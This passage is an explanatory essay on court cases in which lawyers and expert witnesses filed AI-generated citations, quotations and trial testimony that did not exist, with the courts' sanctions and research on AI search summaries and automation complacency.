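This also explains how an expert could make this mistake. In early 2023 Hancock had told Stanford's news service that the best models were accurate 50% or 70% of the time and could make things up. But he seems not to have expected a model to do so while turning his own notes into prose. If he had asked GPT-4o for references at that stage, he would presumably have been more suspicious of them, because he would have known where they came from.

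The other side's lawyers were less sympathetic. In *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute asks how Hancock could have edited the declaration "extensively", as he swore he had, without noticing articles in his own field that he had never heard of. He may have read the paragraphs for their argument and assumed he had added the references himself. Academics do not remember every article they cite, and he had recently compiled a list of many articles. If so, his review was less thorough than "extensively" suggests.

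The lawyers also pointed out that Hancock said he could not remember exactly what he had typed, although ChatGPT keeps a record of past conversations. They asked for the logs to be preserved. The logs would have been much better evidence than his memory because they could show whether "[cite]" was in the prompt and whether the fake references appeared in those places.

Judge Laura Provinzino reached a decision without needing the logs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*, dated 10 January 2025, calls the expert's explanation "helpful, thorough, and plausible", and she did not believe that he had cited fake sources on purpose. She still refused to consider his evidence, because an expert's sworn declaration has to be reliable even if its errors are innocent. She was most troubled that he normally checked citations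 with reference software when he wrote for academic journals but had not done so for the court.

Ellison had asked to file a corrected declaration that replaced the invented articles with real ones, but Provinzino refused that too. The opposing lawyers had argued that the replacements were no better. One was an editorial by Hancock himself, which he now cited for the claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. According to the lawyers, the editorial reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and its suggestion that deepfakes could have a greater impact is only speculation. The lawyers had every reason to read it unfavourably, and the judge did not rule on the point. But a person who looks for a source after writing the sentence can easily end up citing one that doesn't support it, with or without AI.

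Provinzino suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output. Ellison's office said that it had relied on Hancock for the literature and had not known the declaration contained fake citations. As AI spreads through ordinary software, where it can sit beside the spellchecker, witnesses may not think to mention it. Hancock pointed out that companies were building AI tools into Microsoft Word and Gmail, according to Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024). Some lawyers have since blamed their grammar software for fake citations.

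### Formatting one reference in Concord v. Anthropic

The smallest editing job in these proceedings was a single citation. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, over song lyrics. In April 2025 Olivia Chen, a data scientist at the company, filed a declaration that cited an article in *The American Statistician*. The publishers' lawyers told the court that the article did not exist.

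The article did exist, but the declaration gave the wrong title and authors. Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer for Anthropic, explained in May that her team had found the article and that she had given Claude the link and asked it to format a legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers checked the citations by hand and missed the error, along with wording mistakes Claude had introduced in other citations.

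A model asked to format a citation from a link may have to predict the article's title and authors, even though formatting seems even safer than editing because it should only rearrange existing details. A link to a journal article often contains little more than the journal's web address and an identifying number, so the model lacks those details unless the software opens the page. It is unclear from Dukanovic's account whether Claude opened the link. If Claude did not, she was asking it to recall the article, although her request appeared to be only for formatting.

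The mistake was also easy to miss, because the link led to a real article in the right journal, on the right subject. A reader had to compare the title and author names as well to catch it. Judge Susan van Keulen struck out the part of Chen's declaration that relied on the citation and counted the error against the declaration's credibility.

Dukanovic's explanation is easier to believe than most because she could show the court a real article that matched the citation's journal, year and link. Mostafavi had no similar support for his quotations, since nobody could find the quoted words in any court case.

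### A murder trial with four invented witnesses

In the New Mexico appeal, ChatGPT invented evidence. A jury had convicted Oscar Renee Sandoval of murder, and he was serving life in prison. Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer, took on the appeal and filed a brief describing testimony that nobody had given.

The New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt and issued its written order on 9 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that four of the witnesses were "wholly fabricated": police officers Michelle Amarillo and an Officer Sanchez, along with Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. The brief also attributed false testimony to three more people. In the brief, Danny Stanton said that the defendant had threatened him, Linda Stanton described threats to her husband, and Mariah Chavez described the gunman's clothes and appearance.

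Cole (2026), in *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal*, describes the Stantons as made up too. But the order, as Bot Mutiny reports it, lists them only among the people to whom the brief attributed false testimony, not among the fabricated witnesses. If the Stantons and Chavez are real, ChatGPT probably had at least some of the case documents and mixed their names with invented statements, whereas if they are not, it may have had very little case material.

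At a hearing on 21 August, Aarons told the justices that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, and had presumed that it would produce "a bulletproof summary" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). He said he had trusted it because he had heard of doctors using AI for medical research. He described his mistake by saying, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings" (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*).

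He evidently believed that ChatGPT had read the material he gave it and that a summary could contain only what was in that material. Neither belief is unusual. A person who summarises a trial has normally read the transcript or sat through the trial, and would say so if half the pages were missing.

Aarons used ChatGPT for more than a summary, however. He acknowledged using it to prepare the brief, which the court described in its order as AI-generated. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions, *State v. Lopez* and *State v. Manus*. A mistaken belief about summaries cannot explain them. He would have had to read the cases to find the errors, a step lawyers had heard about since *Mata*.

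### What the justices made of his explanation

Justice C. Shannon Bacon did not accept that a lawyer in 2026 could be unaware of AI hallucinations. She told him that lawyers' reliance on them was in the news every day, and that her 13-year-old nephew and 75-year-old stepmother both knew about them. She thought he had either chosen to stay uninformed or taken a gamble.

Another possibility is that Aarons knew AI sometimes invented law but thought a summary of his own documents was safe. Hancock's case makes this more plausible. Most of the news about lawyers and AI has been about invented court decisions, so somebody could follow it closely and conclude only that they must check every case. Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood the degree to which AI could "hallucinate" facts, which is consistent with this explanation. But this is a charitable reading, and the two misrepresented decisions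 count against it.

He had not told his client that ChatGPT was involved or that the court had ordered him to explain the brief, and he had told the family only that there was a problem with the brief. The court found "a lack of remorse and a lack of concern for his client". He has since said that he is remorseful and made an honest mistake.

The court ordered Aarons to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects lawyers' clients and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. He may not appear before the court until any disciplinary case is over. The justices also struck all the briefs in the appeal and gave Sandoval a public defender, so the appeal had to restart with new briefs.

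### How a chatbot can summarise something it has not read

A chatbot has to turn an uploaded file into text before the model can use it. If the pages are scanned images, this step may produce garbled text or none at all. A long file may also exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. The software might then cut the text off, or search the file for passages that seem relevant and give the model only those.

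Trial transcripts are long. A thousand pages at 250 words a page is 250,000 words, or roughly 330,000 tokens, more than many chatbots could handle at once in 2025. A user who sees the uploaded file's name on the screen may reasonably assume that the model has the whole file.

The model then writes a summary from whatever text it received. Predicting tokens does not in itself require the model to stop where its information runs out. A murder trial usually has police officers, eyewitnesses who describe the gunman, and perhaps somebody who heard a threat. A model trained on many accounts of such trials can fill those roles with likely names and statements. One of the false details in Aarons' brief, that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt, is the sort of thing an eyewitness might say.

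None of the accounts of the hearing establishes how much of the transcript the model received, so it is unclear which of these failures occurred. The transcript itself could have caused some of the errors, since Aarons called it computer-generated and speech recognition often gets names wrong. But a misheard name would still belong to a real witness, and misheard names would not explain the testimony in the brief that the court found to be false.

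A complete and accurate source would not have removed the risk. The best system that Das and colleagues tested worked from retrieved legal text and still made some unsupported claims, even when answering single questions. A summary of a whole trial contains many more claims, so even a low error rate per claim could leave several mistakes. In *Farris*, CoCounsel had documents from the lower court and still produced false quotations.

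The *Noland* opinion cites a Forbes article reporting that OpenAI's then-newest models hallucinated 30% to 50% of the time in the company's own tests. That figure is a poor guide to how models perform when editing or summarising, because the tests asked factual questions without supplying a text to work from, and the models are now old. Models are generally better at copying from a supplied text than at recalling facts, which is part of why people come to trust them with their drafts.

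Invented testimony is also harder to check than an invented case. Anyone can look up a case by volume and page number, but there is no public index of what witnesses said at trials. The prosecutors would remember who testified, but a lawyer who joins the case for the appeal may know the trial only from the transcript. That lawyer can reliably check the summary only by finding each statement in the transcript, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

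## Ayinde and Murray: AI output taken for ordinary search results

Mostafavi, Hancock and Aarons knew they were using a chatbot but misjudged what it would do with their text. Other professionals whose filings contained invented sources have said that they only searched the internet or ran a grammar check. If that is true, their mistake was not noticing that a familiar product had changed. They would have had a fairly accurate idea of the older version and not been thinking about language models at all.

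### Sarah Forey's explanations

Sarah Forey was a trainee barrister when she drafted the legal grounds for Frederick Ayinde's claim that Haringey council in London should have housed him during a review of his case. She cited five cases that do not exist. The citation for one of them, "El Gendi", belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. The law centre that had hired Forey repeatedly asked her for copies, but she instead drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors".

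According to the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the barrister first explained herself to Judge Ritchie on 3 April, saying that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list of the principles they stood for, and had "dragged and dropped" El Gendi from the list into the grounds. Ritchie rejected this because El Gendi did not exist, so she could not have photocopied it. He found that she had not cared whether the cases were real, but he could not determine whether she had used AI.

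Two High Court judges then considered whether to start contempt proceedings. In her first witness statement, Forey denied keeping a box and said she did all her research electronically. She also denied using AI for legal research and wrote that she knew it "is not a reliable source". She now thought she had meant to cite a real case, *Kelly v Birmingham*, though she accepted that it concerned a different provision of the housing statute.

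She mentioned AI summaries only in her second statement, which she filed the evening before the hearing on 23 May. She wrote that she "may also have carried out searches on Google or Safari" and may have used AI-generated summaries of the results without realising what they were. Safari is a web browser, not a search engine, so she was either vague about her tools or guessing.

### What the High Court accepted and rejected

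The judges accepted that Forey was extremely junior and apparently working beyond her competence, in difficult circumstances. They gave little weight to her lack of paid databases, because she could have checked the cases on the National Archives' free website. They did not accept the explanation about AI summaries, because they had no evidence that the fakes came from one and her own lawyers had not directly argued it. Her solicitors had searched the internet for the five cases and found only Ritchie's judgment and reports of it. Forey could not produce her list, because she had deleted it in April after a senior colleague told her to use a recognised legal search engine instead.

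The judges thought that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used generative AI and signed an untruthful denial, and that either would be contempt. They decided not to start proceedings, partly because the facts would be hard to settle in contempt proceedings and partly because her supervisors might share the blame. They referred her to her regulator and listed the truthfulness of her accounts among the matters to investigate.

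Neither possibility covers the account in her second statement, that she had copied AI text from a search page without recognising it. If so, her denial was wrong but honest. The judges had little reason to consider this further without evidence. But the solicitors' failed search is only weak evidence against it, because an AI summary is written in response to a search and may not appear in a later one.

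One misleading summary could not explain all of the other evidence against Forey. The judges noticed that the grounds were formulaic and used the American spelling "emphasized", although she used the English spelling in her letters. This suggests that she had used whole generated sentences, not just a few case names. In a separate county court case that April, another barrister found more nonexistent cases in documents Forey had written.

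In *Al-Haroun*, which the judges heard alongside *Ayinde*, the solicitor had relied on research by his client, who openly said that he had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. The High Court believed that the solicitor had not known they were fake, partly because one was attributed to Judge Dias, who was dealing with the case herself, and nobody trying to deceive her would have chosen it.

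### The first result in Google Scholar

The junior solicitor in *Murray v Victoria* gave a much simpler explanation and did not change it. Her firm, Massar Briggs Law, represented the Wamba Wemba people in a claim to traditional land in Australia. In January 2025 it filed a document with many footnotes citing anthropological and historical reports. Another organisation had to produce those reports, and after long searches of its own database and public ones, it concluded that most did not exist and others were wrongly cited.

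*Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group* (2025), a Federal Court of Australia decision, summarises the solicitor's affidavit. She said she had written footnotes while away from the office, without access to the firm's copies of the reports. She searched Google Scholar, considered the results, and used the first one, believing it was the right citation. When the other organisation raised the possibility of AI, she repeated the searches and got different results, which she could not explain. She had used Google Scholar regularly at university and never had this problem.

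Judge Murphy thought generative AI had probably produced the false citations, "possibly associated with Google Scholar". He made no firmer finding, and his reasons mention no search records or expert evidence, so it remains unclear how the citations arose.

Google Scholar is an index whose ordinary results are records of documents. Someone who always took the first result would sometimes cite the wrong document, which could explain the footnotes that cited real reports incorrectly, but not the larger number that cited documents that don't exist. Google Scholar also lists some works found only in other documents' references, so an invented reference in somebody else's paper can appear as a result, but this is unlikely to explain most of a long list of footnotes. She may have used ordinary Google, with an AI summary at the top, and remembered it as Google Scholar, or she may have used a chatbot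 and not admitted it. Her second attempt produced different results, which is consistent with generated text because it varies between attempts, but search rankings change too.

Murphy did not refer the solicitors to the regulator or name the junior one. He ordered the firm to pay the costs that the false citations had caused the other parties. He thought the main mistake was that nobody had checked the footnotes against the reports, which were in the firm's office.

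### A guess about Google's "AI Mode"

Tahir Mohammed, a British immigration adviser, submitted grounds of appeal that cited "Horleston", a nonexistent case with the citation of a real one about equal pay. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the judges quote his first answer, in which he blamed human error and confirmed "unequivocally" that he had not used a language model to draft the grounds. He later went through his browsing history, found nothing that explained the case, and conceded that AI must have created it. At the hearing, his best guess was that he had accidentally clicked "AI Mode" during a Google search.

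The judges tried Google's AI themselves. Depending on how they worded the question, it named different panels of judges who had supposedly decided "Horleston", all of them plausible for the period. Their test shows that Google's AI could add false details to a fake case once somebody had named it, but not that a search would have produced "Horleston" in the first place.

The dates are also a problem, because the grounds were from March 2025 and Google did not launch AI Mode in Britain until that July. British users already had AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary results, and Mohammed may have been thinking of those. He also admitted using ChatGPT to improve emails to clients and summarise official letters, so he had ready access to a chatbot.

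### "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot"

404 Media found shorter explanations of this kind in American court files. One New York lawyer wrote that a clerk had drafted the document and "reports that she used Google for research on the issue". The lawyer was only passing on the clerk's account, and "used Google" could mean that the clerk read an AI summary, followed a link to a page with fake citations, or used Google's chatbot.

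Another New York lawyer said he had used "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot". No such product exists. Westlaw belongs to Thomson Reuters, and Copilot belongs to Microsoft, not Google. He may really have lost track of which program had produced what, which is easy with several open on one screen. But he also blamed malware and unauthorised remote access for changing the cases in his document, which makes him an unreliable source on the software he used.

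The lawyer in Washington, D.C. who had used Lexis's AI also named Grammarly and ProWritingAid, two programs for correcting and improving text. The lawyer had used ProWritingAid to change all the square brackets to round ones, and claimed to have been "unaware quotes had been added". Nobody would expect changing brackets to add a quotation. But naming a program is not evidence that it caused the error, and the Louisiana lawyer had wrongly blamed Westlaw Precision.

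### How generated text got into older products

Search engines put short answers above their links long before they used language models to write them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that such features have been growing for over a decade. Google's "featured snippets", for example, are passages copied from a web page. A snippet can mislead by leaving out context, but its words appear on the page it came from.

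Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024. They appear in much the same place, but a language model writes them from pages that the search system has retrieved. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that people choose to open a chatbot but get AI Overviews as part of an ordinary search. Google reports that the feature has more than 2 billion users.

Writing software changed in a similar way. Grammarly corrected grammar for years before adding a feature in 2023 that writes and rewrites whole passages. Microsoft started selling Copilot inside Word the same year. The new features appear beside the old ones, and a user clicks to accept a generated sentence much as they would to accept a corrected comma.

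People keep their old habits with a product they have used safely for years because they have no obvious reason to start checking it for invented sources. Warnings about ChatGPT don't help people much if they don't think they are using AI. Mohammed's firm already had a policy against using AI for legal grounds, and he says he believed he was following it.

Lawyers' searches may be especially likely to bring up an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. About 65% of the searches phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with under 10% of the others. Among searches of six or more words, 58% did. A search such as "does a council have to house someone during a review" is both phrased as a question and longer than six words. However, more than half of the searches in the study were about sport, and only 9.6% of those about law and government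 produced an overview.

The researchers also split the overviews into about 98,000 claims and used another AI model to compare each claim with the pages that the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the mission only loops around it. The true rate may be somewhat lower, because the researchers left out social media and YouTube pages, which could have supported some of the claims. These figures do not measure how often overviews invent court cases.

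### What people do with AI summaries

For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Chapekis and colleagues studied the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. About six in ten had at least one search that month that produced an AI summary. They almost never opened the sources the summaries cited.

| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
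|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

*Share of visits to Google search pages, from Chapekis and colleagues.*

The researchers reloaded the search pages in April to see which had overviews, so some people may have seen a different page in March. The comparison also cannot prove that the overviews caused the gap, because searches that produce overviews differ from other searches. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and for each person's habits.

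A later experiment, Agarwal (2026), gives better evidence of cause because it randomly assigned people to ordinary Google or to a version without AI overviews. Where an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no clicks by 34.5%. The experiment ran for two weeks in early 2026 with over 1,000 participants, according to the researchers' article in ProMarket.

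These studies measured clicks, and someone who knows that AI wrote a summary may still not open its sources. Xu and colleagues suggest that many users may not realise the answers are AI-generated, but they tested the summaries rather than the users. There is therefore good evidence that people seldom check AI summaries, but much less evidence that they fail to recognise them. The summaries are labelled "AI Overview", which slightly weakens any claim not to have known that AI wrote them.

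Most everyday searches also have low stakes. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. A lawyer preparing a court document has far more reason to open the source. But someone who only wants a reference for a footnote may find everything they need in the summary and easily overlook that they haven't opened the source.

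### Whether "I only searched" is a convenient denial

There are good reasons to doubt these explanations. By 2025, using ChatGPT was a well-known mistake for a lawyer to admit, while searching the internet was routine for lawyers. The explanation is also hard to disprove if nobody saved the search page. The lawyer in *JNE24* gave a similar explanation before he admitted using two chatbots. In *Bandla*, an English case that the High Court discusses, a former solicitor cited 25 nonexistent cases, denied using AI, and never explained where they came from.

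A lawyer who falsely denies using AI may still have believed that the cases were real. In a 2025 case, a barrister named Rahman did not immediately admit using ChatGPT, but he insisted that the invented case he had cited was genuine because ChatGPT had confirmed it, according to the immigration law service EIN. The tribunal found that he had acted without integrity but had not at first known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Furman's argument that knowingly citing fakes would be irrational helps show that lawyers believed in their cases, but not that they were honest about using AI, since hiding it may seem rational to somebody in trouble.

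However, saying "I only searched" does not excuse lawyers, because the High Court held that they must check AI research just as they must check information from an internet search. Denying AI use can also make matters worse, since Forey's signed denial was one of the two grounds on which the judges thought she might be in contempt.

The *Murray* solicitor's account is the most believable of the three. She gave it in her first affidavit, it fits her inexperience and the way she was working, and she volunteered that she could not reproduce her results. She may still be wrong about which tool she used. Mohammed's account is weaker because he reached it by elimination, though he did volunteer that he had used ChatGPT on clients' documents, which the judges treated as a breach of confidentiality. Forey's is the weakest because it was her third explanation, and she offered it only as a possibility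 after deleting the list that might have supported it.

In *Pasuengos (No 2)*, a 2026 Australian migration case, a junior solicitor accepted that three nonexistent cases had come from online research and AI-generated material. The New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI* describes the source as an AI-assisted Google search. The judge still referred both the junior solicitor and the principal to their regulator.

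## Johnson v. Dunn: lawyers who knew the risk and still filed

In May 2025, Matthew Reeves was a partner at Butler Snow, a large American law firm that was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. He admitted to a federal judge, Anna Manasco, that he had taken false citations from ChatGPT without checking any of them, and that he had known his firm restricted this use of AI. He did not say that he had mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine.

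### What the firm had told its lawyers

*Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) describes the warnings Reeves had received. In June 2023, the month of the decision in *Mata*, Butler Snow's general counsel emailed every lawyer at the firm that a language model's output "can appear perfectly researched and logical while in fact it is wholly inaccurate". The email also required anyone who wanted to use such a program for legal research to get written permission from the head of their practice group and to check the results by traditional methods. When the firm gave its lawyers access to CoCounsel in January 2025, it told them to verify all its output.

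Some of the firm's lawyers had published articles about the dangers of AI in legal work. A colleague had mistakenly added the name of one of them, Lynette Potter, to one of the two faulty motions.

Reeves had Westlaw, whereas Schwartz had turned to ChatGPT for lack of anything better. Reeves had used ChatGPT since about March 2024, at first to look up diets, family trips and colleges for his son, and later at work for background on witnesses and a survey of prison policies. The order does not record whether those answers were right, or whether anyone asked him how likely he had thought ChatGPT was to invent a case. What he believed when he used the citations is therefore much less clear than what the firm had told him.

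### How the citations got into the motions

The plaintiff, Frankie Johnson, was in prison, so the defence needed the court's permission to question him before trial. Everyone agreed that it could, and disagreed only about when. William Cranford, who worked under Reeves, drafted the motion. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases showing that questioning could go ahead while other disputes about evidence continued, and added four citations to the draft. A few days later he added one more to a second motion, on whether vague, general objections are valid.

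All five citations were false. ChatGPT cited *United States v. Baker* at 539 F. App'x 937, in a series for less important appeals decisions. A real *Baker* appears at 529 F. App'x 987. The two citations differ by one digit in the volume and one in the page, so the fake could easily pass for a typing error. But the real case is about a criminal sentence, not questioning witnesses. The Westlaw number for "Wilson v. Jackson" leads to a maritime injury case.

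In *Wadsworth*, missing dates and page references could have alerted a reader to the fake cases. Here, ChatGPT supplied both, along with Westlaw numbers for four of the five citations. A reader would have had to look up the cases to discover the problem, but checking any one of the four in the first motion would have been enough.

Nobody checked the citations. Cranford told Manasco that he checked the facts, grammar and typing in drafts a supervisor had revised, but typically not any citations the supervisor had added. William Lunsford, who headed the practice group, did not read the first motion. He "briefly scanned" the second on a Sunday night, concentrating on the facts and headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He explained that Reeves had already reviewed it, and that he would have read it more closely if he had been the only reviewer.

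Neither man knew that Reeves had used ChatGPT, so they were mistaken about where the citations had come from. Lunsford said that when he or Reeves added a case to a draft, they usually took it from an earlier brief. If a case came from an earlier brief, somebody had presumably looked at it once. The assumption had apparently done no harm before. After the hearing, 28 lawyers from another firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings going back to April 2023 and found no other fabricated ones.

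### Why Manasco thought a fine was not enough

Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. That requires bad faith, or conduct extreme enough to amount to it. Ignorance of what ChatGPT did was a possible defence in *Mata*, but Reeves could not use it because his firm had warned him. Manasco called his conduct "recklessness in the extreme". She reached a similar conclusion about Cranford and Lunsford because they had made no effort to verify what they filed. She did not sanction the firm because she thought it had acted reasonably.

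Butler Snow argued that the law in the motions was correct, as the corrected motions showed. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck". She thought that a lighter sanction for that reason would make unverified AI more tempting to lawyers "who are already confident in their legal conclusion".

She then listed earlier penalties, mostly fines of $500 to $5,000, and decided they were not working. If they were, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also noted that modest penalties have little effect when the client keeps the lawyer. Alabama's attorney general had told her, through a staff member, that Lunsford was still his "counsel of choice". So she removed all three men from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the bodies that license them. They also had to send her order to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every case they were working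 on, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow.

The number of cases is weaker evidence against fines than Manasco suggests, because lawyers' use of AI was growing and nobody knows how many cases there would have been without fines. But she has a point about incentives. A lawyer who thinks there is a 1% chance of a fake citation, and expects a $5,000 fine for one, faces an expected cost of $50, which is less than the cost of an hour spent checking. Losing the case and having to tell every client about it is a much bigger deterrent, at least for a lawyer who considers the odds.

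### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Nine months later, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, had to apologise for the same kind of error, as Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported. The firm had filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings, and lawyers at another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed problems with it. On 18 April, Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, wrote to the judge that some of the errors were AI hallucinations.

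Sullivan & Cromwell's letter in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026) describes stricter rules than Butler Snow's. Lawyers at the firm must complete two tracked training modules before they can use generative AI. The modules cover invented cases, inaccurate quotations and what has happened to other lawyers, and in them the firm tells its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm also has a separate procedure for reviewing citations in any document, whether or not anyone used AI.

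Whoever used the AI did not follow the policy, and the ordinary citation review then missed the fabricated citations. The second failure is probably more worrying for other firms, because a review of every citation is supposed to catch fabrications even when nobody admits to using AI.

Dietderich attached corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. He wrote that some of the errors seemed to be at least partly manual, and the list does not identify which, so it cannot be used to count hallucinations. Some corrections give a case a different volume, page and year, while another mainly changes capital letters.

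The letter is good evidence of what the firm had taught its lawyers, because it describes the content of the training and quotes the office manual. It is much weaker evidence of why somebody ignored the training. It does not name the AI tool or the person who used it, and it does not attribute the mistake to a deadline, although the motion was an emergency. A commentary in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) calls the mistake "clearly the handiwork of an associate", on the grounds that nobody would pay Dietderich $2,500 an hour to do research. The guess is plausible, but Reeves was a partner too. Dietderich signed the letter alone and did not blame anyone else.

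The firm also had a reason to stress its training, since strict rules make the failure look like one person's lapse. Other prominent firms have had similar trouble. Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions* describes how an opposing firm tried to challenge what it calls inconsistencies in Richards, Layton & Finger's account of AI errors in a filing.

### Forty-six errors in Florida

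Kenneth Keefe, a Florida lawyer, represented a company and others in an appeal over a dispute with U.S. Bank. In *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, Rothstein-Youakim (2026) counted at least 31 hallucinations in one of Keefe's briefs and 15 more in the next. Keefe said he had not understood the risk, but the judges did not believe this was still possible.

Most of the cases were real but did not support the points Keefe cited them for. He cited a decision about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption as authority on good-faith buyers of property. The opinion lists only one case that does not exist, so checking only that each case was real would have missed nearly all of the bad citations.

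U.S. Bank's lawyers pointed out that two of the decisions did not support him. His next brief contained 15 more errors, including further false claims about some of the same cases. Whatever he knew about AI in general, he had by then been warned about his own citations, as Feldman had been in *Flycatcher*.

In January 2026 the court ordered Keefe to file every case he had cited and mark the supporting passage in each. More than a month later, he responded with a short unsworn filing. He wrote that he had missed the order, and mentioned preparations for a trip to Japan. He also wrote that he had used AI as a "supplemental research tool" and "did not fully appreciate that such tools can generate inaccurate or nonexistent citations" unless the user verifies each one.

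The judges rejected the first part because so much of his argument rested on false authority that AI must have been his main or only research tool. On the second part, they wrote that it "defies belief" for a lawyer to plead ignorance after three years of publicity since *Mata*. They fined him $1,500, including $500 for the late response, ordered him to pay U.S. Bank's fees for answering the faulty brief, and referred him to the Florida Bar.

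That is a judgment about what lawyers in general must know by now, so it is not direct evidence of what Keefe knew. His wording is also ambiguous, because someone who did not "fully appreciate" a risk may have known about it and thought it was small. Aarons was similarly vague in New Mexico when he said he had not understood the degree to which AI could invent facts.

### Deadlines, delegation and signatures

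If the lawyers knew the risk, the simplest explanation for the filing is lack of time. Reeves sent back his changes to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, which suggests he was tired or overloaded, though the order does not record him using this as an excuse. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

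Cranford corrected the grammar in Reeves's additions but didn't check the citations. Time pressure can explain why a lawyer skips some checks, but not why he corrects grammar instead of checking citations. A lawyer with only ten minutes should check whatever is most likely to be wrong, so one who uses them to fix grammar is probably mistaken about where the errors are likely to be.

Delegation makes this worse, because each person can assume that another has done the checking. In a case over the Trump administration's mass layoffs, a lawyer named Greaves had AI draft a motion and sent it to an associate for fact-checking. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, he reviewed the cited cases "generally" but did not check the quotations, some of which were false. His firm also had AI policies. He knew AI had written the draft and arranged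 a check, so he more or less understood what needed doing, but neither he nor the associate caught the errors.

At Butler Snow, a supervisor added false citations to a more junior lawyer's draft. Junior lawyers can expect a supervisor to read their drafts sceptically, but they rarely feel entitled to question the supervisor's changes, so the usual order of review leaves nobody who is expected to check those changes. The firm has since said it needs to make clear that junior lawyers who sign a document must verify it, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them.

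The firm's permission rule may also have discouraged lawyers from disclosing that they had used ChatGPT. Lunsford, who would have had to approve any request in his group, had never received one. A lawyer who has broken such a rule has a reason not to mention it, so colleagues don't know that the draft needs extra care. Cranford might have looked up the cases if Reeves had told him they came from ChatGPT.

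### Automation complacency

People also tend to watch an automatic system less closely once it has worked steadily for a while. Researchers call this automation complacency, and much of the early work on it concerned pilots. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do a simulated flying task in 30-minute sessions. The volunteers steered, managed fuel and watched the engine gauges, while an automatic system also watched the gauges and dealt with most of the faults. The system was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers, while for others it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

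The researchers measured how often people noticed faults that the system had missed. People using the steady system noticed about a third of them, and people using the changeable one noticed about four fifths. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well with either system. So the problem appeared when people had other work and the system's behaviour gave them no reason to look.

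This fits Lunsford better than it fits Reeves. Lunsford had worked with Reeves for more than a decade and said he had never known him to add a citation without validating it. In this comparison, Reeves was the steady system, and Lunsford, busy with other work, had stopped watching. A volunteer in the experiment who stopped looking at the gauges would have seen very few faults, however many there were. Manasco was unimpressed by Lunsford's statement because Lunsford had described no way of knowing whether Reeves validated anything.

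The comparison is more speculative for Reeves and ChatGPT. He had used it for over a year without any trouble that the order mentions, and may have come to trust it. But checking a citation is different from watching a gauge, because a lawyer can look up the case at any time before filing and a fake will still be there. The experiment also concerned people who failed to notice faults, whereas Reeves did not check the citations at all.

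### What people who know the warning may still believe

A lawyer can know that ChatGPT sometimes invents cases and still misjudge how often or when it does so. Three mistaken beliefs of this kind would explain much of what these lawyers did, but no judge questioned the lawyers closely enough to establish that they held any of these beliefs.

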